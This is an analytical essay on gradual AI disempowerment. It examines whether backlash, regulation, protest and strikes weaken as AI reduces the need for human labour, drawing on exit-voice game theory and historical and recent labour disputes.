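# Do the forces that could stop AI disempowerment depend on the human leverage AI erodes?

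## What is the argument that resistance to AI disempowerment undermines itself?

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them, without any sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the idea in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, which appeared as a preprint in January 2025 and then at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In more familiar stories of AI catastrophe, a system abruptly outwits the people in charge of it, but gradual disempowerment requires no rebellion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, stressed that it can happen even if AIs do exactly what their owners ask and don't conspire with each other.

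*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how this might feel from the inside. A financial firm installs AI trading systems that beat human traders. Politicians take on AI advisers and win elections. Both feel more powerful, and their rivals copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI's strategy, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better plan. Officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them.

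### What human influence rests on

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between explicit and implicit influence over institutions. People exert explicit influence on purpose, by voting, striking or buying elsewhere. They have implicit influence without campaigning for it, because institutions have always needed human work and thought to run. A government needs clerks to collect taxes and willing police officers to put down a riot. It can therefore do only what those people will tolerate, and it has to keep them healthy and educated enough to be useful.

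That is also why implicit influence can fade without anyone noticing. Suppose a tax office replaces 500 clerks with software. Elections go on as before, and the office's accounts record the saving on wages but not the loss of 500 people who could have refused an order. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people find it hard to see how much this influence matters because they have never lived without it.

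Kulveit writes in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025) that civilisation serves human interests mostly because humans are extremely useful to it, and that we should expect it to serve them less once they are not. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expresses a similar worry in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he writes that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for ordinary people. He fears people will lose leverage, which here means the ability to make an employer, a government or another powerful party worse off by withholding something it needs.

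People who doubt that AI will disempower humans say that humans will fight back. A counter-force is anything that pushes back as disempowerment advances. The argument is about what makes counter-forces effective, mainly public backlash, regulation and the withdrawal of labour. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on how to rebalance power in the age of AI, gives a longer list that includes lawsuits and consumer choice as checks on companies, and civil disobedience and juries that refuse to convict as checks on the state.

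A strike is the clearest example. The employer loses output for as long as it cannot replace the strikers. If machines can take over their work right away, it loses very little.

Public backlash threatens a minister only when angry people can vote the minister out, or fill the streets and bring ordinary business to a halt. People don't need a job to vote, as pensioners and the unemployed show, but an election result takes effect only if officials, police and soldiers act on it. For now, people do those jobs, and they can refuse to serve a leader who ignores the result.

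Regulation gets most of its force from voters and willing officials. Elected politicians have to want a rule, often because their voters do, and then inspectors, judges and civil servants have to enforce it. A government might also restrain AI for its own reasons, such as a fear of losing control of the technology, but rivalry between countries discourages this. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the path from human-level to superhuman AI, notes that a country that slows down alone has to worry about its economic and military position.

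### The dependence claim

In engineering, a balancing loop is feedback that works against a change. When a room cools, for example, the thermostat turns on the heating and the room warms up. A reinforcing loop amplifies the change that set it off, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker.

Sceptics of gradual disempowerment expect AI to set off a balancing loop. As more people lose their jobs, public anger grows, politicians pass rules, unions call strikes, and the replacement of workers slows. *From AGI to ASI* treats this as a real possibility, describing backlash, accidents, regulation and deliberate slowdown as interacting forces that could hold AI development back. However, *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), a paper on complexity in AI governance, warns that the feedback from regulation is often late and indirect, and that it may reinforce a trend as well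 as dampen it.

Now suppose that the heater runs on a battery, and that the battery loses power in the cold. The colder the room gets, the harder the thermostat calls for heat and the less heat comes. The dependence claim is the claim that resistance to AI works like this: the counter-forces draw their strength from the leverage that AI erodes, and so weaken as disempowerment advances. Step by step, it runs:

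1. Backlash, regulation and strikes change what a firm or a government does only so far as the people behind them have leverage over it.
2. That leverage comes from the work and cooperation that people can withhold: their labour, the taxes they pay out of their wages, their service as officials, police and soldiers.
3. As AI takes over this work, firms and governments have less need of people's labour and cooperation.
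4. The same takeover of work is what drives disempowerment forward.
5. Therefore, as disempowerment advances, backlash, regulation and strikes lose strength.

The argument assumes a forecast, that AI will take over that much of the work. The steps most open to dispute are the claims that influence depends on leverage and that leverage depends on work.

The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), disputes the link between influence and leverage. He observes that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies rarely unite against anyone except extreme criminals, because there is too little collusion. Cowen sees no good reason to think that AIs will collude either, and he expects checks and balances to last "forever". He is right that weakness alone does not get anyone robbed, since someone else must have both a motive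 and the means. But Cowen's individual is protected by laws that also protect millions of others whose work society needs. The dependence claim is about what happens when society no longer needs any of these people's work. Mowshowitz also objected that Kulveit and colleagues never assume collusion. In their account, competition causes the harm, because those who keep humans in charge of decisions lose out to those who do not.

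How much human leverage depends on work is harder to judge. If human labour had no economic value, people might still have some residual leverage through owning property, going to court, rioting or voting. Nobody knows how much, and even writers who accept the conclusion disagree about where leverage comes from. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise tax, arguing that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure its citizens have a say. Mowshowitz, who otherwise agrees with them almost entirely, doubts that this link matters much. He cites the politician Mitt Romney's remarks about the 47 per cent of Americans who, Romney said, paid no income tax, but who could still vote. Mowshowitz thinks the threat of physical rebellion and the system's need for people to do the work matter more, and he expects both to disappear.

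The dependence claim concerns people's means to resist, but their motive may grow as those means shrink. People who lose their work to a machine, or watch their children fail to find any, have more reason to fight. Suppose, very crudely, that the pressure people exert is M × L, where M is how badly they want to resist and L is their leverage. If M doubles while L falls by a third, the pressure rises by a third. If L falls by nine-tenths, M has to grow tenfold just to keep the pressure the same. These numbers are invented, but they give a reason to be careful about treating protests as evidence of leverage. A large and furious movement may be a sign of motive alone, and leverage may fall for quite some time before pressure does.

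So the conclusion is that the same amount of anger produces weaker resistance, which could be a modest claim or a very strong one.

The weak version of the argument is that AI erodes only some of the forces that could stop disempowerment. For example, strikes might become less effective while elections remain effective, and voters could use elections to make up for the lost power of strikes. Few sceptics would need to dispute this, since their balancing loop would still work.

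In the middle version of the argument, all the counter-forces weaken. This is more troubling, but weakened forces can still stop disempowerment if it is advancing slowly enough. For example, in a country where AI does 30 per cent of the paid work, workers and voters might have lost some of their leverage but still have enough to force through a law that freezes the share at that level.

In the strong version of the argument, all the counter-forces weaken faster than the need for them grows. Most people in the same country are comfortable at 30 per cent and see little to fight about, and by 80 per cent, when they see the problem clearly, they have almost nothing left to withhold. Something like this version would have to be true for the loss of influence to be "effectively irreversible", as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

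People who share the fear do not always go that far. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which compares a future state funded by AI to states funded by oil, urges legislators to tax AI before governments lose all incentive to look after their citizens. That advice makes sense only if governments still have some of that incentive. Amodei worries about economic leverage too, but he thinks the public backlash against AI could be a corrective. He complains that it lacks focus and is directed at issues such as data centres' water use.

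### Wouldn't people notice and stop it?

Kulveit and colleagues raise this question themselves and answer "not necessarily". They point more to the way the economy, the state and culture influence one another than to people failing to see the problem. If citizens try to use the state and public opinion to protect human jobs, the companies that profit from replacing workers have a strong incentive to push politicians and the public the other way. The more workers these companies replace, the more money they have to do this, and each policy that favours them brings in more. AI may also give states new influence over what people read and believe, which would make it harder for citizens to organise.

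Mowshowitz doubts that governments could agree to limit the use of powerful AI if they cannot agree to pause its development, because the limits would have to hold in every firm and country, and any that held out would gain an edge.

Kulveit also describes a pattern in how people respond to the argument in conversation. He calls it a shell game, after the street trick in which the pea is always under another shell. When told that automation may wipe out human economic power, people reply that the state will redistribute the money. When told that a state with less need of workers may stop listening to them, they reply that democratic institutions and cultural values will prevent it. When told that culture itself may drift once human minds no longer carry it, they turn back to the economy or the government for a fix. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, he grants that each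 reply is reasonable on its own. But he objects that the economy, the state and culture are all coming to rely less on humans, so each proposed fix relies on a system that is itself weakening, and puts more strain on it.

A basic income illustrates the problem. Before automation, a worker has two protections: an employer who needs her labour, and a state that needs her taxes and cooperation. Afterwards she lives on a monthly payment from the state and depends on its willingness to keep paying. If a tax on AI profits funds that payment, the government also no longer needs to rely on her wages for revenue. This is awkward for Kulveit and colleagues, who suggest a progressive tax on AI revenues as one remedy, though they acknowledge that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

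The burden-shifting argument is a good reply to anyone who assumes that AI cannot weaken the state's protection of people, but it does not prove that this protection will fail. The economy, the state and culture may all come to need people less, but at very different speeds. If governments still need their citizens for twenty years after employers stop needing them, people would have those twenty years to write new rules. Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people can deal with problems this slow as they emerge. Kulveit gives a reason to expect the failures to be linked but does not say how closely.

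### A society without opponents

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes the sharpest version of the sceptics' complaint. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) examines the Kulveit paper and a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller AI harms accumulate until society collapses. He says both accounts rely heavily on reinforcing feedback but leave out feedback that would slow the process down. Both present people as "relatively static onlookers" to technological change, which he finds hard to square with history. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines two decades later. More recently, Hollywood's writers have struck for rules on AI, and protesters have gone on hunger strike against the companies building it. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who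 may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were.

Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in which the mere anticipation of advanced AI prompts enough action to redirect the technology, possibly before it arrives. If that is right, the heaviest resistance could come early, while workers and voters still have most of their leverage, which would weaken the strong version of the dependence claim.

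He concedes that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and that the outcome of any larger upheaval is unpredictable, since a failed revolt can entrench the order it attacked. He also expects some people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry to form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" and defend it.

Jedlička's charge that the Kulveit paper has no balancing feedback is a little unfair. Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that voting, consumer choice and the need for human labour have kept institutions roughly in line. These are balancing forces, which they argue AI will break down. Jedlička himself notes that they briefly consider revolt and assume that an AI-enhanced security apparatus would contain it. Their answer to him is the dependence claim, which says that opposition exists but fails. If the strong version of that claim is true, they are not overlooking anything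 when they describe people protesting and still losing ground. If it is false, or true only of strikes, then Jedlička is right that they have left out the thing most likely to stop the process.

Neither side has the evidence to settle this. Jedlička mostly explains why people would come to hate AI and how they might band together, and says much less about what they could then withhold. His historical cases, from the machine-breakers to the screenwriters, also come from societies that still needed most people's work, so we can't use them to judge how resistance would fare in a society that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues also lack direct evidence, since they say nobody has yet seen such a society. The closest evidence comes from partial cases, such as employers who can keep the machines running through a strike, or governments that rely on oil revenue.

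## When does protest force a government to give way?

Knowing what makes protest work helps us judge whether AI weakens it. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people unhappy with a firm or a government can either leave or complain, which he called exit and voice. In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) turned his idea into a game-theory model that gives the exact conditions under which complaining works.

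The game has two players, a government and a citizen, who can also stand for a group that has already organised. Before the game starts, the government has taken something from the citizen, perhaps by raising a tax, cutting a service or removing a right. Clark, Golder and Golder set the value of this benefit at 1 and measure everything else against it.

The citizen then has three options. She can exit, which means accepting the loss but changing her behaviour to make the best of it, for example by emigrating, voting for the opposition, moving savings abroad or working less. She can use voice, by protesting or lobbying to get the benefit back. Or she can carry on as before, which Clark, Golder and Golder call loyalty, though they admit that the word is a euphemism, since a "loyal" citizen may be stuck.

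Exit is worth E to her, and putting up with the loss is worth 0. If E is above 0, she has a credible exit threat, a real option to leave or withhold support that would be better for her than putting up with the loss. Voice costs her c, which covers her time and any risk of losing her job or going to prison. L is the value to the government of keeping her loyal, for example because she votes for it or pays taxes. (In the crude formula for pressure earlier, L stood for leverage as a whole. From here on it is only the government's side of it.)

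If she protests, the government either returns the benefit or ignores her. If it ignores her, her last choice is whether to leave or stay.

### Solving the game

We can solve a game like this by working backwards from the last move. Suppose L = 1.4, E = 0.2 and c = 0.1, and the citizen has protested but the government has ignored her. She loses 0.1 by protesting, whether she then leaves or stays. If she leaves, she ends up with 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If she stays, she gains nothing to offset that loss and ends up with −0.1. So she will leave.

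The government can foresee this. If it ignores her, it keeps the benefit but loses the citizen, for a payoff of 1. If it gives way, it loses the benefit but keeps the citizen, for a payoff of 1.4, so it gives way. The citizen can foresee that too. At the start, she expects 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 from protesting, 0.2 from leaving and 0 from doing nothing, so she protests.

If L is 0.6 and nothing else changes, the citizen would still leave if the government ignored her, but the government now keeps the benefit because 0.6 is less than 1. Her protest fails and she ends up with 0.1, when she could have had 0.2 by leaving without protesting. If she knows how little the government values her, she won't protest.

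A high L does not help the citizen if she has no good alternative to staying. With L = 1.4 and E = −0.2, she will stay whatever happens, so the government can ignore her and keep both the benefit and the citizen, for a total of 2.4.

In general, the government gives way only if L is greater than 1 and E is greater than 0. Even then, the citizen protests only if E is at most 1 − c, because otherwise leaving is better for her than a successful protest.

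| | No credible exit threat (E ≤ 0) | Exit is worth something (0 < E ≤ 1 − c) | Exit beats a successful protest (E > 1 − c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent government (L > 1) | She stays and loses the benefit | She protests and gets it back | She leaves, though the government would have given way |
| Autonomous government (L ≤ 1) | She stays and loses the benefit | She leaves without protesting | She leaves without protesting |

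A government depends on a group when it values the group's continued support more than what it could take from the group, so that L, the ratio of the first value to the second, is above 1. Dependence therefore varies with the group and with what is at stake. A government that values pensioners' support at £14 billion will back down over a £10 billion cut to pensions (L = 1.4) but not over a £20 billion cut (L = 0.7).

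The sharp threshold at 1 arises partly because the government in the model can only return everything or nothing. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, an earlier paper by Gehlbach, treats voice as a way for members of an organisation to win a share of the gains from preventing their exit. In that model, concessions could shrink gradually as a government needs people less, with no clear point at which protest stops working. But a government that loses nothing when people withdraw their support still has no reason to make concessions to keep it.

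### How AI could change the outcome

The dependence claim is mainly about L. Kulveit and colleagues argue that as the average person contributes less in tax and to society generally, the state loses less by rolling back citizens' power. In the game, this is a fall in L. Clark, Golder and Golder apply the same reasoning to oil revenue, which can free a government from needing its taxpayers.

L may fall even before a machine takes anyone's job, because it can include the present value of everything a citizen will contribute in future. If a worker is worth 0.14 a year to the government and has ten working years left, L is 1.4, ignoring interest. If ministers come to believe that AI will do her job after four years, L drops to 0.56, even though she is working as hard as before. Jedlička argues that the expectation of advanced AI could set off resistance early, but the same expectation within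 government could also lower L early. This effect is limited because politicians with an election next year rarely plan ten years ahead.

A group's leverage also depends on how easily it can be replaced. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models bargaining between humans and AI systems. It finds that even when an AI needs what humans supply, if several identical groups can supply it, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. The same logic applies to a government that can choose between clerks and software. Once the software is good enough, the clerks' work is worth at most the cost and trouble of switching.

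AI could also raise L for some people. If AI does nine-tenths of a job but the rest still needs a person, the few people who can do the rest may become very hard to replace. Mohseni allows that new tasks for humans may keep appearing, in which case AI's dependence on humans might not end.

The effect on E could go either way. Clark, Golder and Golder note that skilled workers tend to have better exit options because they can switch careers more easily, but this helps them little if AI can do the new job too. Someone who lives on a state payment may also have a poor exit option if the state can stop the payment when she causes trouble. But cheap AI tools might help her start a business or work in a country whose language she doesn't speak. In a democracy, voting for another party is also an exit option, and it takes almost no effort. Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*,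 adds that this option is credible only if the challenger can credibly offer voters something better.

AI could help citizens most by reducing c. It can draft a legal complaint, explain a 900-page bill or put people with the same grievance in touch with each other. It could also raise c by helping the police identify everyone at a march. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI-run government may become too complex for people to understand or criticise, and it is hard to protest against a decision you can't follow.

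However, c affects only whether the citizen protests, not whether the government gives way. In the earlier example, with L = 1.4 and E = 0.2, if protesters lost their jobs and c rose to 0.9, a successful protest would be worth only 0.1. That is less than E, so the citizen would leave quietly, even though the government would have given way. If AI brought c back down to 0.1, she would protest and win. Easier organising therefore helps people who have leverage but haven't been using it. If L were 0.6, the government would ignore her even if AI reduced c to zero.

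That may slightly understate how much AI could help protesters, because Clark, Golder and Golder deliberately set aside the problem of getting people to act together. One taxpayer's loyalty matters very little to a government. If AI helps a million scattered taxpayers act as a group, it makes their loyalty matter and also makes it easier for them to protest.

Citizens can also lose when L, the value of their loyalty to the ruler, has not fallen. Wiens extends the game to a ruler who faces ordinary citizens and an elite and can satisfy only one of them. If both have credible exit threats and the ruler needs both, the ruler sides with the group whose loyalty is worth more. Suppose the value of citizens' loyalty stays at 1.4 while that of the companies running the government's AI systems rises from 1.2 to 1.8. The government needs its citizens as much as before but now sides with the companies.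 The dependence claim, which is about people becoming less useful, does not cover this case.

A more hopeful argument is that AI may make a country so rich that looking after people costs a trivial share of its income. In the game, the government would then gain very little by taking the benefit, so even weak leverage would be enough to protect the benefit. Mohseni agrees that growth makes people cheap to satisfy, but replies that a party that neither needs them nor cares about them still has no reason to do it. So growth helps only people who still have a little leverage or whose government cares about them a little, and a government in an arms race may find a use for every pound it can save.

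### What a government needs people for

Treating L as a single number hides the main disagreement. Wiens lists several ways people can be loyal to a ruler, including paying taxes, voting for the incumbent, complying with the law and taking up arms against a rival. For simplicity, we can split L into three parts, which are labour and taxes, votes, and public order (the value to the government of people not rioting or blocking the roads). We made this split for illustration. It is not part of the published model, and the numbers are invented.

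| | Labour and taxes | Votes | Public order | L today | L when labour is worth nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government that mainly needs workers | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Government that mainly needs votes | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| The same, but votes lose half their force along with labour | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

All three governments start with L at 1.4, above the threshold of 1, so all three would give way to a protest today. When labour loses its value, the government that mainly needed workers no longer gives way. The one that mainly needed votes still does, because votes and public order are together worth 1.2. AI could therefore eliminate the value of human work and still leave people able to force a government to back down, as long as the other parts of L add up to more than 1.

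Adding up the parts assumes that they are independent, and the last row shows what could go wrong if they aren't. Votes matter to a government only if losing an election removes it from office, and that may depend on the people who work as officials and soldiers. In this example, the government stays dependent only if votes keep more than four-fifths of their force.

A worried person and a sceptic can therefore accept the same game and still disagree about how much votes contribute and whether that contribution survives without labour. Mowshowitz, who doubts the importance of tax, disagrees with Kulveit in this way. Both think people are losing leverage, but they weigh its sources differently.

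AI might also reduce the vote part directly. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who need majority support for their policies and can pay to shift public opinion. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, they divide the public faster. A government won't give back a benefit worth 1 to keep votes that it could win with an advertising campaign that costs 0.3. But its opponents can buy the same tools, and in the model, competition between elites can reverse the effect.

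Protesters' leverage from labour may be hard to rebuild once it is lost. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that societies could come to rely on AI-run infrastructure that they cannot switch off without risking collapse, while people lose the skills needed to take back control. If voters regretted automating the tax office, for example, there would not be 500 trained clerks ready to return.

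### Why silence is hard to read

Clark, Golder and Golder show why we can't tell how much power people have from how often they protest. In a second version of their game, the government first decides whether to take the benefit at all. If it depends on a citizen who has a credible exit threat, she keeps the benefit without having to protest, because the government knows that if it took the benefit, it would have to give it back or lose her.

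People who can credibly threaten to exit may stay quiet because they have no need to protest. One example is the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family that reportedly controlled 40 per cent of the country's stock market in the late 1990s and whose motto translates as "To be, not to be seen". A citizen with no exit threat also stays quiet, because she knows that protest would be a waste of effort.

In this second version, protests happen only because people don't know everything. A citizen may march because she believes the government needs her, and then find out that it doesn't.

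A government may also need its people more than their silence suggests. Most observers thought East Germany's communist government was stable and fairly independent of its citizens, who had mostly obeyed it since the war. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out for the first time since the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Crowds soon protested in Leipzig and East Berlin, and the government eventually opened the Wall. It had needed its citizens all along, but could ignore them because they couldn't leave.

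This makes gradual disempowerment difficult to detect. If L falls from 1.1 to 0.9, the change may go unnoticed until the government next wants to take something away. A calm decade of automation might mean that people are still too powerful for the government to provoke, or that they have given up. A government may also still depend on a population that is quiet under heavy surveillance.

Clark, Golder and Golder find that citizens with no credible exit threat sometimes win if the government can't tell them apart from citizens who have one. For example, nurses who can't afford to walk out may get what they want if ministers believe they might. Something similar could happen with AI. A government that has never run its hospitals or tax offices without people may not want to find out whether it can, so protest might keep working for a while after people lose their leverage, until someone tests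 whether they are still needed.

### When people have no way out

*Taking Voice Seriously* (2022), an article in *Perspectives on Politics*, disputes the game's implication that people who cannot leave have no power. It argues that being trapped often makes people organise. For example, parents who cannot afford a private school have more reason to get together and demand a better state school than parents who can quietly move their child out of a failing one.

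The article borrows the example of a dictator considering a fivefold increase in the price of water. Nobody can give up water or buy it elsewhere, so the increase would make everyone worse off at once. Each person can also see that others have the same reason to act, and a few protesters can quickly become a crowd. Friendships and local ties help people organise, and these ties grow where people stay in one place.

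A government can also learn from protest. A dictator might double the price of water, then triple it, and back down at the first sign of unrest. Even a greedy ruler doesn't want to tax farmers so heavily that they eat their seed corn, because there would be nothing to tax the next year. The article cites research finding that rulers of agricultural societies were more likely to set up councils where they found it hard to judge how much tax people could bear.

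This is a fair criticism of the condition on E. Clark, Golder and Golder assume that groups have already organised and, in their basic game, that the government has complete information. They also treat politics as a fight over a fixed benefit, with no shared interests. If those assumptions are relaxed, people without an exit can influence a government.

But the objection weakens the condition on L much less, because in each of its examples the ruler needs something from the protesters. The dictator fears being overthrown, the early rulers wanted next year's harvest, and elected governments want votes. A ruler who lives on other income has no use for a warning about seed corn. The article accepts that, under the game's assumptions, an organised group would still have to threaten to rebel or withdraw its votes.

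Information could still influence a government that cares about its people for their own sake. The government in the game cares only about the benefit and what loyalty brings it, whereas real ministers sometimes want children to be well fed whether or not their parents are useful. Mohseni's model includes such care, and where human leverage has gone, only care keeps people as well off as they were before AI. The government might then treat people well, but they would have no way to make it do so.

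Trapped people could also make a government need them, or at least need them to stop protesting. For the government that mainly needed workers, L is 0.6 once labour is worth nothing. If people organise so well that public order is worth 0.7 to it instead of 0.2, L rises to 1.1 and the government gives way. This is the best answer *Taking Voice Seriously* offers to the dependence claim, because it works even if no one has a job.

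Protest can force a government to give way only if the disruption does enough damage. In Mohseni's model, people have leverage from being needed and from being able to do damage, and the second kind depends on how large the damage is relative to what the other side can produce. Damage of £10 billion is a tenth of a £100 billion economy but a hundredth of a £1 trillion one. If AI makes the economy ten times larger, protesters have to do ten times the damage to have the same effect, unless they can find a weak point such as a power supply. A government with automated police might also prevent the damage.

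*Taking Voice Seriously* argues that governments respond most when leaving is either very easy or nearly impossible. In between, people's exit options are too poor to make leaving a good threat, but not poor enough to drive them to protest. Many people who lose their jobs to AI could end up in this middle range, with worse work or a modest state payment. If they stay there while the government gradually stops needing them, they may start to organise only when it can safely ignore them.

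The dip in the middle is still a hypothesis, and the article calls for experiments and observational studies to test its account. People might not stay in that dip for long because, according to Jedlička, movements can spread quickly even when the grievance behind them grows slowly.

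## Does a strike still work when machines can do the job?

An employer facing a strike, much like the government in the game, gives way if doing without its workers would cost more than meeting their demand. The dependence claim is easiest to check with strikes, because people have been striking over machines for two centuries and we can look up who won.

In 2000, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguished structural power, which workers have because of their place in production, from associational power, which they build by organising through unions, parties and agreements. A crane driver who can hold up a container ship has structural power even if she has no contact with a union, while a strike fund is a form of associational power. Beverly Silver's *Forces of Labor* (2003) divided structural power by source. It can come from the labour market, when skills are scarce or unemployment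 is low, or from the workplace, when a few people at a bottleneck can stop everyone else's output.

When a machine can drive a port's crane, the driver's skill is less scarce and the port no longer depends on her to load ships. She can still join a union, pay into its fund and vote to walk out, but her strike won't delay the ship. Nissim and Simon (2021), in *The future of labor unions in the age of automation*, argue that intelligent machines undermine unions' traditional sources of power in this way.

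### A strike as a contest of losses

During a strike, the employer loses output and the workers live on strike pay lower than their wages (Balcázar 2022, *Unions and robots*). Each side bets that the other will give in first.

An imaginary factory has 500 workers who each earn £200 a day, or £100,000 in total. Its output is worth £1 million a day after the cost of materials. During a strike, the employer loses any output it can't produce without the strikers, but saves their wages. We can ignore strike pay.

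| Output that machines sustain during the strike | Employer's net loss per day | Workers' loss per day | Employer's loss for each £1 the workers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | £700,000 | £100,000 | £7 |
| 50% | £400,000 | £100,000 | £4 |
| 80% | £100,000 | £100,000 | £1 |
| 90% | £0 | £100,000 | £0 |

Suppose workers strike for a 20 per cent rise that would cost their employer £5 million over a year of 250 working days. If machines can maintain 20 per cent of output, the employer's losses pass £5 million on the eighth day, by which time the workers have lost £800,000 in pay. If machines can maintain 80 per cent, the employer's losses take 50 working days, or ten weeks, to reach £5 million. By then the workers have also lost £5 million in pay, as much as the rise would have given them in its first year.

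The strike loses all its force once machines can produce 90 per cent of the output, because the wages the employer saves cover the loss of the remaining tenth. An employer in that position might well question whether it needs 500 workers at all.

Real strikes are more complicated than this example. A car maker can run extra shifts afterwards to build the cars it missed, and a film studio can release what it has already shot, but a newspaper can't sell Tuesday's edition on Wednesday. Stocks and patient customers therefore partly protect an employer from a strike, as machines do in the example, but only until the stocks run out.

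### When a few workers can stop everything

Machines can do most of the work in normal times yet sustain little of the output during a strike. Suppose the factory automates nine-tenths of its work and keeps 50 of its 500 people, but the machines jam every hour and only those 50 know how to clear them. If they walk out, production stops. The employer loses £1 million a day and saves £10,000 in wages, so its net loss is £99 for each £1 the strikers lose. The 450 people who were replaced have lost their leverage, but the remaining 50 each have far more than they had before.

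Then the firm buys a machine that clears the jams, and the 50 workers lose almost all the leverage they had gained as the factory automated. Some workers' leverage may therefore rise for years and then collapse, so how much they have now is a poor guide to how much they will have later.

Dockworkers are the best-known example of the rise. From the 1960s, shipping containers let far fewer of them handle far more cargo, so each remaining worker could hold up more trade.

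Balcázar acknowledges in a footnote that automation can strengthen skilled workers, since they can do more harm by striking. But he thinks another effect outweighs this. Unions tend to narrow the pay gap between skilled and unskilled members, so a technician whose market value is rising has less to gain from joining one. As a result, the workers who could do the most harm by striking may be the least interested in acting together.

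AI engineers are in roughly this position. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) writes that they have bargaining power because companies want to hire many more of them than there are. In 2018, Google employees pressed the company to back out of Project Maven, a US military AI project, though Reis notes that such resistance seems to have lessened since. As long as AI can't do their jobs, these engineers could slow it more directly than almost anyone else, but most have chosen to build it.

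Being essential is also risky. In 1981, American air traffic controllers, who could apparently stop the country's air traffic, struck illegally and ignored a court order to return. President Reagan sacked more than 11,000 of them and banned them from federal service, while supervisors and military controllers kept a reduced schedule running. The controllers had judged the daily damage correctly but underestimated how long the government would put up with it to avoid giving in.

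### The Times, with and without its printers

Printers at *The Times* of London fought the paper's owners twice over much the same technology. The first time, in December 1978, the owners suspended publication in a dispute with the print unions over staffing and computer typesetting. The paper stayed shut for almost a year because the owners could not produce it without the printers, who were still setting the type when it returned.

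Rupert Murdoch bought the paper in 1981. His company, News International, secretly equipped a new plant at Wapping in east London with computers that let journalists type their stories directly into the system. When about 5,500 print workers went on strike in January 1986, the company sacked them and moved production of its four national papers to Wapping. The papers kept appearing, and the strike collapsed after just over a year. The strikers got some redundancy money but did not get their jobs back.

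Between the two disputes, the share of output that the owner could sustain without the printers went from none to nearly all. That fits the dependence claim very well. The technology made the printers replaceable, but Murdoch still needed other workers and a helpful legal system to replace them. Members of the electricians' union operated the Wapping plant, most of the journalists agreed to move there, and lorry drivers delivered the papers past the pickets. If any of these groups had refused, Murdoch would have been in serious trouble. New laws had also restricted sympathy strikes, and a court seized the funds of one of the print unions.

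### What workers won while employers still needed them

Hollywood's writers went on strike in May 2023, about five months after ChatGPT appeared. At the time, AI could write a script, but not one a studio would want to film. The writers stayed out for 148 days. Actors joined them in July and stopped most of the remaining production, so the writers did not win through their own leverage alone.

The writers' contract said that AI could not count as a writer and that studios could not require writers to use it. Studios also had to tell writers if any material they handed over came from AI. The union could take breaches to arbitration, but it first had to find out about them, which was hard if a producer drafted an outline with a chatbot and didn't say so. The contract ran only until May 2026, and writers then had to bargain again with studios that had access to far better AI.

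Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts got a longer deal. About 45,000 of them stopped work for three days in October 2024 and went back after port employers offered a 62 per cent pay rise over six years. The two sides left automation until January 2025, when they settled it under threat of a second strike. The contract, which runs to September 2030, bars fully automated equipment. It allows semi-automated cranes, but employers must agree staffing levels with the union, including extra dockworkers when a port adds such cranes.

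A short stoppage was enough because most of these ports need workers to unload ships, and cargo can't easily go elsewhere. The dockworkers used that leverage to delay the machines that would have reduced it. Election-season politics also shaped the terms. President Biden declined to use his legal power to suspend the strike, and Donald Trump backed the union on automation before the January deal.

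Video game performers had a harder time. They struck for almost eleven months, from July 2024 to June 2025, over the use of AI to copy their voices and movements. Game companies could hire non-union performers or record abroad, and some kept production going by signing interim agreements with the union. The performers eventually won higher pay and rules on consent and disclosure for digital replicas.

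The contract also lets performers suspend their consent during a strike, so that a company cannot use their replicas to make new material. This directly answers the dependence claim, because the union saw that a company could use a performer's replica to break the performer's own strike and bargained to prevent it. But the clause won't stop a company from using a synthetic voice that isn't based on a particular person, and the performers could win the clause only because companies still wanted them.

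### The disputes of 2026

The largest AI-related strike of 2026 took place at Hyundai, South Korea's biggest car maker. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas, and plans to start using Atlas robots at its plant in the US state of Georgia in 2028. The robots will sort parts at first, and Hyundai expects them to assemble components by 2030, according to Carscoops' *Hyundai Settles With Striking Workers Worried Robots Will Take Their Jobs* (2026).

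Hyundai Motor's union demanded guaranteed employment before the robots arrived. Lee (2026) reported in June, in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, that more than 86 per cent of its roughly 40,000 members had voted to strike. They began with short stoppages in July and held their first full-day strike in ten years on 21 August.

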